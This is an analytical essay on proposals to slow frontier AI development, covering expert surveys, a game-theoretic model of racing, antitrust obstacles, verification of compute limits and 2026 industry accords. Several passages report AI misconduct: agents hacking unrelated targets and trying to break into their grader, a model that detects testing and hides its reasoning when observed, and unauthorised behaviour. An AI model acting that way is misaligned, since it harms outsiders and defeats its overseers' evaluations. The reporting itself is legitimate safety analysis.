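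Researchers' trust in the Chinese government varied much more with where they had studied than their trust in the US government did. Those with a first degree from an American university gave the Chinese government a trust score of 0.14, while those with one from a Chinese university gave it 1.30. The two groups gave the US government similar scores, 1.08 and 1.00. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 people, so the scores are only rough.

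The same researchers ranked "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" last among 13 issues that companies and governments should manage carefully. They rated it 1.77 out of 3, while the American public rated it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have thought the risk was real but doubted that careful management would help. Many signatories of the 2026 statement treated competition between countries as a central problem, so researchers asked today could well answer differently.

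### How policy experts compare

Experts in foreign policy and national security are more used to thinking about treaties than AI researchers are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a survey of 111 of them, conducted between April and July 2026. 93% wanted some regulatory standard for AI in cybersecurity, but they split almost evenly over its form, with 36% preferring a mix of federal and sector-specific rules, 31% rules for each sector and 26% mandatory federal requirements for all sectors. Similarly, insiders agree most when a question leaves out the details.

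On AI in the command of nuclear weapons, 72% of respondents supported confidence-building measures, 62% supported red lines on specific uses, and 59% supported using AI to help verify treaties. The 62% is hard to compare with the divided views of the 2025 interviewees, because a rule that AI must never order a nuclear launch is easier to define than a rule about when AI research has become too automated. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the 2025 letter calling for a prohibition.

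In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report what foreign policy experts expect by 2035, not what they want. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. They considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. An insider who shares these expectations might support a global agreement and still see little point in campaigning for one before an accident.

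### Whether the most worried people want the strongest measures

The surveys barely test whether the researchers who fear a catastrophe are the ones who want a slowdown. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 35% wanted slower progress. With those percentages, anywhere from 0 to 35 of every 100 researchers could hold both views. AI Impacts has published its anonymised data, so someone could measure the overlap if enough people received both questions.

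The nearest result comes from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Respondents who wanted safety research to have higher priority, and those who knew more about it, were more likely to support one modest measure, pre-publication review. However, the survey's definition of safety included ordinary reliability, so a respondent could want more priority for safety research without fearing a catastrophe.

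The Institute for Security and Technology also compared the chance the same people gave to an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people with the highest chance they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. This includes people who gave the same answer to both questions and may have found the risk just acceptable. The published summary does not show whether the 61% were also more likely to support red lines.

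The table lists the measures from least to most demanding. Its percentages come from different groups answering different questions, so a drop from one row to the next is only a rough guide to the difference in support.

| Measure | Group | Support | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher priority for AI safety research | Conference authors | 68% | 2019 |
| Higher priority for AI safety research | Conference authors | 70% | 2023 |
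| Better verification tools | Insiders | No survey result found | – |
| Review of risky research before publication | Conference authors | 59% | 2019 |
| Outside audits before deployment | Safety and governance experts, half from AI companies | 98% | 2023 |
| Registering large training runs with a government body | The same experts | 78% | 2023 |
| Notifying other companies before deployment | The same experts | 42% | 2023 |
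| More worried about too little regulation than too much | AI experts in the United States | 56% | 2024 |
| A specific law, SB 1047 | Current and former company staff | 113 signatures, share unknown | 2024 |
| Slower progress that affects all projects equally | Conference authors | 35% | 2023 |
| A slowdown at one's own company if rivals slow down too | Frontier staff | No survey result found | – |
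| A pause if tests find "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities | Company staff in the GovAI survey | 22 of 25 | 2023 |
| Red lines for automated AI research | 25 interviewed researchers | Divided | 2025 |
| A treaty against AI that improves itself autonomously | Some of the same researchers | No count published | 2025 |
| A ban on AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | Average of −0.91 on a scale from −2 to 2 | Published 2025 |
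| A prohibition on superintelligence | Insiders | No survey result found | – |

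## Why shared concern does not by itself produce a slowdown

Conditional support for a slowdown matters because two companies that both fear a catastrophe and prefer that everyone go slower may still race each other, or may both slow down voluntarily. The outcome depends on how much each company thinks it would lose in a catastrophe and what it expects its rival to do.

### A game between two companies

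A small game with illustrative numbers shows how this works. Two companies share a market worth 100. If both race or both slow down, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does. A catastrophe destroys the market, and each company also loses L, the value of everything else its leaders care about, such as their own lives.

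A company's expected payoff is its market share times the chance of no catastrophe, minus L times the chance of a catastrophe. If both companies race, for example, each gets 0.80 × 50 − 0.20L, or 40 − 0.20L.

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 40 − 0.20L | 68 − 0.15L |
| Company slows down | 17 − 0.15L | 47.5 − 0.05L |

Both companies always do better if both slow down than if both race, but neither controls what the other does. If the rival slows down, slowing down too is better only when 47.5 − 0.05L > 68 − 0.15L, which means L > 205. If the rival races, slowing down is better only when 17 − 0.15L > 40 − 0.20L, which means L > 460.

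| L | Both race | Both slow down | Racing alone | Slowing alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 42.5 | 53 | 2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 300 | −20 | 32.5 | 23 | −28 | Do the same as the rival |
| 500 | −60 | 22.5 | −7 | −58 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

Below 205, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company races, although both would be better off if neither did. Between 205 and 460, it is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each company wants to slow down only if the other does, so they could end up both slowing down or both racing. Above 460, each slows down whatever the other does.

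Axios called the companies' real situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold when L is 300. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would also gain by racing after all its rivals had slowed down, and Axios gives no evidence that AI companies would.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development meets this condition and concludes that coordinating on AI is harder than controlling nuclear weapons was. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, disagrees in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He argues that a catastrophe could be so costly that a company or country would want to slow down if it expected its rival to do the same, even without a treaty or penalty. He builds on Katja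 Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts. Grace complains that people who think they might build a godlike machine dismiss coordination as unrealistic.

In the game, the disagreement is about whether L is above 205, which is about twice the value of the whole market. An engineer who counts her own death and her children's would probably put L far above 460. A company that counts only money might put it near zero, because it can't lose more than everything it has. Staff can therefore be terrified while their employer still gains by racing.

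Even leaders who care about survival may race if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors. Suppose a company puts the risk at 10% if it races alone and 20% if only its rival races. It would then slow down alongside its rival only if L were above 490, and would never slow down alone. If two companies with L at 300 both thought this way, both would race, even though they can't both be the more careful one.

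### What a survey, a letter and verification can change

| L | Survey | Public letter | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 205 | Can make a company rethink how bad a catastrophe would be, but learning that the rival is worried does not make slowing down pay | Can persuade a government to penalise racing | Can make a penalty enforceable, but does not help without one |
| 205 to 460 | Can show each company that the other may be willing to slow down | Can also show each company that the other knows this | Can show that the rival really has slowed down, which is reason enough to follow |
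| Above 460 | Not needed, since each company slows down anyway | Not needed | Not needed |

When L is 100, a company gains 18 by racing if its rival races, and 10.5 if its rival slows down. A penalty of more than 18 would therefore make slowing down the better choice in both cases. Without a penalty, a company that could see its rival had slowed down would have a better opportunity to race.

Repeated play could replace the penalty as a deterrent. If the companies played the same game every year, and each raced forever after the other first raced, a company that cheated would gain 10.5 once and lose 22.5 in every later year. But Dasdan points out that this works only if players are patient, the game continues indefinitely and everyone can see what the others do. Verification could meet the last condition. However, if the first company to build superintelligence wins permanently, the game ends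 there and the winner faces no later losses.

When L is 300, a company gains 9.5 by slowing down if its rival does too, and loses 8 if its rival races. It should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do so. This threshold is 70% when L is 250 and 13% when L is 400. A modest rise or fall in trust could therefore change what both companies do. Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will defect can be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

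Suppose both companies have L at 300, and each privately learns from a survey that the other would slow down if its rival did. Each may still worry that the other hasn't seen the survey and will race because it expects to be alone in slowing down. A public letter can remove this doubt by creating common knowledge, because everyone who signs can see that the others have signed and knows that they can see it too.

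Some organisers and signatories of public statements wanted to make shared concern visible. The 2023 Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said it was meant "to create common knowledge" of how many experts take severe risks seriously. According to akrolsmir's copy of the comments on "Pacing the Frontier", John Schulman signed partly for this reason, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and different companies see that the others also want to slow down. Such knowledge is useful because some people support a slowdown only if others join. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

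But the July letter only made it common knowledge that many employees think the world may need tools for pacing. It did not show that their employers would slow down if others did. Hardly anyone outside four American companies signed it, so it could not establish what Klingner hoped for between the United States and China.

Companies' own promises have a different problem, which is that a company can make them without intending to keep them. Felstead quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with L at 300 would say this sincerely, but one with L at 100 might say it while planning to race, because it also gains when its rival slows down and then gains more by racing. Accepting inspections that would expose cheating is better evidence of sincerity, because a company that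 planned to cheat would have more to lose from them.

### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down could be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

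The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can be sure the others will follow. A formal contract to pause is the riskiest. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back the others. Felstead's central point is that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

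Safety might not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. He thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because the possible harm is much greater. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials don't.

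In the game, when L is 300, expected legal costs of more than 9.5 for each company that joined an agreement would cancel the advantage of slowing down together. Each company would then do better by racing, whatever its rival did, and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The law can therefore undermine an agreement even if the companies would eventually win in court.

American antitrust officials mostly doubt that companies need an exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration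 on safety, and that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Part of this dispute comes from people using "cooperation" to mean different things. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for companies to talk about safety. Amodei had asked for only a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. A 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats is a precedent for the safety conversations, but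 Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter may therefore be right about sharing warnings even if Felstead is right about an agreement to stop.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the law shielding some joint research from antitrust claims would give only partial protection. Felstead suggests new federal guidance but thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He considers such a law unlikely to pass soon.

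Some politicians want companies to act without waiting for such a law. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called on frontier companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their statement shows political support but can't protect the companies from a federal case or a private lawsuit.

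### Verification

The most detailed plan for verifying a slowdown comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement focuses on chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive, specialised and made by only a few suppliers.

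The draft would prohibit training new models with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller amounts would be unrestricted. Countries would locate existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access.

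These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 whose training took about four times the permitted maximum. People could still use existing models.

Chips are only part of the problem, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At the eight-month rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A new model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the draft's limit after 16 months. A pause could slow this progress by leaving fewer chips for experiments, but automated AI research could speed it up.

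Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Carlsmith thinks that a determined government could enforce such a ban at home fairly well, but that one country would struggle to detect another's secret, state-backed research. He compares this with the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme, which continued for years despite an international ban that had no effective means of verification. He also thinks that surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research would itself be frightening.

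Carlsmith concludes that controls on computing power could probably hold for at least a few years, but that uncontrolled research might make a pause of several decades impossible. He also thinks the early years of a pause would be the most useful, because researchers could make the easiest safety improvements first.

Imperfect verification can still be useful. When L is 300, a company that thought its rival only 40% likely to slow down would race, but inspections that raised this to 60% would persuade it to slow down too. Inspections have to do more in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival has a reason to cheat and inspectors must catch cheating often enough for the penalty to deter it.

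### China and companies that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably give them a couple of years before someone else caught up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies slowed down together, they might therefore gain only a quarter to half of that time before losing their lead, unless China also slowed down or chip restrictions held it back.

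Carlsmith uses a race between two countries to ask whether each would slow down if it trusted the other. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither country rushes. If your country expects the rival to rush, it has a strong reason to rush too, since being first lowers the risk and gives it more influence over what follows. But if it expects the rival to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

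Whether a country should rush after learning that its rival has held back depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a world shaped by your own country is worth 100. Rushing alone is then worth 50. If neither country rushes, there is a 90% chance of a world shaped by both, so holding back is better if that world is worth more than about 56. If a shared world is worth the average of the two countries' preferred worlds, holding back is better as long as a world shaped by the rival is worth more than about 11. Someone would therefore rush only if they considered the rival's victory almost as bad as extinction.

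Some people see the race in nearly those terms. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In the two-company game, if a company that races alone takes the whole market instead of 80% of it, a company will slow down alongside its rival only if L is above 375, and will slow down alone only if L is above 800. Two companies with L at 300 would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

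Alongside his slowdown, Amodei proposed restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and strengthening protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would give American companies more time to slow down without losing their lead, but Beijing has already responded angrily. Carlsmith notes that countries can use both incentives and pressure, but that pressure becomes more dangerous as it approaches cyberattacks or military strikes.

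A company that stays out creates a similar problem within one country. Suppose a third company's work keeps the risk at 8%, instead of 5%, even when the first two slow down. Slowing down then achieves less, so even if one of the first two slows down, the other will do the same only if L is above about 314. A single holdout could therefore undo an agreement between two willing companies with L at 300.

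Carlsmith is more hopeful about coordination within a country, because a national government can bind holdouts by law. He would ban dangerous AI development until a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards, much as governments do for commercial flights. Between countries, Scher and colleagues would first offer benefits such as security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, then impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a country's work on superintelligence.

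### Who controls the brake

A body strong enough to stop everyone could abuse its power. Carlsmith does not think this is a serious objection to most national regulation, because the regulator does not have to own the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several companies can still compete to make them.

This separation is harder to maintain between countries. Suppose an international agency has to decide whether an American company may train its next model. To judge whether the training is safe, inspectors may need to see the company's most valuable methods, and the United States would expect any inspector connected to China to pass them on. Leaked methods would also help secret projects and shorten the pause. Countries could share their methods openly, but the leading country would lose much of its advantage. They could also refuse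 to approve any new training, but Carlsmith thinks a pause with no way to end it is bad policy and harder to agree on.

Because no neutral body exists, countries might combine their work in one international project, or one country might use military superiority to enforce the rules. Either approach could put very few people in control of AI. Scher and colleagues would give authority to an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. They accept that their plan creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they believe the current course creates more. They also acknowledge that the plan would end the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information, delay useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

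Continuing the race could also leave power with one company or government, so this danger doesn't decide the question. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving the rules an expiry date. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest in the matter, but a law made in public would address his objection better than a private agreement would.

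### When refusing to slow down is not a coordination failure

All the obstacles so far assume that the companies would prefer a joint slowdown. A company that sees no risk of catastrophe would not. In the game, it expects 50 if both companies race, 50 if both slow down, 80 if it races alone and 20 if it slows down alone. It races whatever its rival does, and gains nothing from an agreement. If delay also costs it money, it would prefer both companies racing to both slowing down. Carlsmith says that such a company is playing neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Better verification wouldn't persuade it to slow down, though evidence about the danger might.

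Someone who takes the danger seriously can still think a long slowdown would do more harm than good. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today. Safe superintelligence might extend their lives enormously, but some of them would die during every year of delay. Even if the initial risk from AI were 99%, the value of waiting would depend on how quickly it reduced that risk. Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years at most is usually worthwhile.

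The result depends heavily on how many people would die while waiting. Carlsmith puts the average annual risk of death at about 0.75%, while Bostrom uses 2.5%. If safe superintelligence would end ordinary death, and a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 5%, as in the game, people alive today would benefit from a delay of up to about 20 years on Carlsmith's figure but only six on Bostrom's. Carlsmith also gives great weight to future generations. He puts the annual chance of a non-AI disaster that ends humanity's prospects at about 0.1%, so for them another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that.

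Other objections are about how governments would carry out a slowdown. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a good reply to the claim that regulation would ruin the industry, but it doesn't show that a regulator could keep up with AI. Carlsmith worries that a badly run slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

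Outsiders can struggle to tell whether companies failed to coordinate or did not want to slow down. No company paused after the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023. Felstead's explanation is that companies did not trust the others to follow. Amodei instead writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. His account is convenient for a company that kept training, but it fits the AI Impacts survey from the same year, in which most conference authors did not choose slower progress even with rivalry set aside.

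## What company leaders proposed and what their companies did

Altman declined to sign the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. Two months after the letter, he and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published the post *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the leading developers would need to coordinate. Governments could merge the main projects into one, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year. They also suggested an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use.

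Three years before their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", OpenAI's leaders suggested an annual limit on capabilities, which would be a demanding form of pacing. But they did not offer to limit OpenAI in the meantime, and they warned that trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that by 2025 OpenAI's safety rules also allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, tell the public, and judge that looser requirements would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the clause works in the opposite direction from conditional support, because a careless company could lead a more careful one to lower its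 standards.

### How Amodei changed his mind

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei would also have preferred more time, but he thought China was the obstacle because an agreement that both sides could enforce would be very hard to reach.

He was blunter in an essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. He argued that if one company stopped, others would continue, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi interpreted this as a commitment to keep racing. Amodei did think democracies could slow down slightly if they denied their rivals advanced chips, using some of the resulting lead to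 build AI more carefully.

That summer Amodei and Hassabis made narrower proposals. Hassabis called for a standards body for frontier AI. Amodei wanted mandatory testing, and his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also argued for letting governments intervene when a company wants to deploy a dangerous system. Neither proposal directly limits the speed of development, because a company whose models passed every test could keep improving them as fast as it liked.

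On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

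Both reasons make a slowdown more valuable, but they don't answer his January objection, since neither makes a rival or the Chinese government more likely to join in. He tried to deal with that problem in a three-step plan:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
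2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei wanted companies to use the extra time for alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

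His position changed less than the two essays suggest when read side by side. He gave up the view that a substantial slowdown is impossible, but in January he already wanted to use chip restrictions to gain time and spend some of it on safety. In September he wanted to spend much more of it on safety. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

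### OpenAI and the other companies respond

OpenAI's leaders also spoke of slowing AI development. On the day "Pacing the Frontier" came out, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a post, "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards.

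Three days before Pachocki's post, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI. On the day of the post, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a step towards the automated AI research that worries many of its staff. This is consistent with Pachocki's wording, since someone who thinks companies can't continue at full speed for much longer may still think they can continue for now.

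That week Altman told employees that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with several rivals, though some might refuse, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. OpenAI declined to comment. After Amodei's essay appeared a few days later, Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. He promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

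Alberto reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release what they developed. Under Musk's version, the public would get new models later, but companies could still use them to build the next ones, which is the part of the process that alarmed Amodei.

By mid-September, the heads of four frontier companies had publicly backed pacing in some form. State legislators wanted them to negotiate what the legislators' joint statement called a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". No such framework seems to have followed by early December. The companies did sign two other joint documents, but neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

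### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". It is not legally binding, but the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its measures into law later.

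Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't set a common testing method or create a government-appointed auditor.

The auditor's job is also fairly narrow. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause under which outsiders assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass if those controls worked as it intended. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have a wider task, because they would also help assess whether the models themselves are aligned.

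Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, by contrast, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the White House shares that view, the Accord could make a binding limit less likely, because officials can treat the problem as solved.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere.

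The Paris signatories promised more openness than the Accord's signatories did. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, covering both misuse and loss of control, and to put the results that are safe to share in a public repository. Developers agreed to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their systems and have a way to shut those systems down. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, which many staff at frontier AI companies have wanted. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

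| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google and Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI and Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Attended the meeting, did not sign | Signed |
| US government | Signed | Attended the meeting, did not sign |
| Outside checks | An auditor of the company's choice | Independent experts, with some results made public |
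| Limit on the pace of development | None | None |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how much the Call can achieve without China, the United States, Google and Meta. It is unclear why Google and Meta stayed out. Both had accepted outside auditors in the Accord six weeks earlier, so they can't have objected to outside scrutiny in principle. They may not have wanted to publish results, or may have preferred an agreement the White House had approved.

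These two documents concern transparency and shared testing, measures that insiders already supported overwhelmingly in 2023. Outside evaluators could later help verify a slowdown, but so far the companies have agreed only to let others observe part of how they develop AI.

### OpenAI's pauses and releases

OpenAI is the only company besides Anthropic that appears to have interrupted frontier training for safety reasons in 2026. Axios attributes a pause in parts of OpenAI's model development to the Hugging Face attack, while 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. These may well be the same pause, since OpenAI would have had good reason to worry about Astra's hacking ability just after its agents had broken into another firm. Pausing on that scale leaves scarce computing power idle while rivals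 continue their work.

According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released Astra even though testers had told the company that they could not say whether the model was safe. Around half the time, the model could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. 80,000 Hours blames competition for the release, since every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers.

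A few weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI instead halted the rollout of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The following day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. So OpenAI's leaders have both overruled and followed their safety staff within a year. They may have learned from the attacks to take such warnings seriously, or they may have wanted to avoid another public failure.

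Its record on embedded evaluators is mixed as well. About three weeks after Altman promised them employee-like access, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been its main contact with METR, for reasons the two sides dispute. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the promise excellent but finds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully kept it. Both let evaluators in, but even a company with nothing else to hide has valuable methods it doesn't want outsiders to see. International inspectors would face the same problem, which arose here between a company and evaluators it had invited.

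### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur lists what the company is doing with the extra time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

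Smaller-scale research continues during Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next AI model. The company has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He argued that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

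In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of six weeks. A figure far below six weeks is plausible because Anthropic's existing models can still help with research and its rivals are still training their own.

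Both claims can be true, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic might lose to its competitors, while the forecasters are describing how much time everybody gains. Together they suggest that a company that slows down alone gives up a lot for very little extra safety, much as we would expect from the two-company game. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic if it prevents the theft of a model, or if other companies follow by delaying too.

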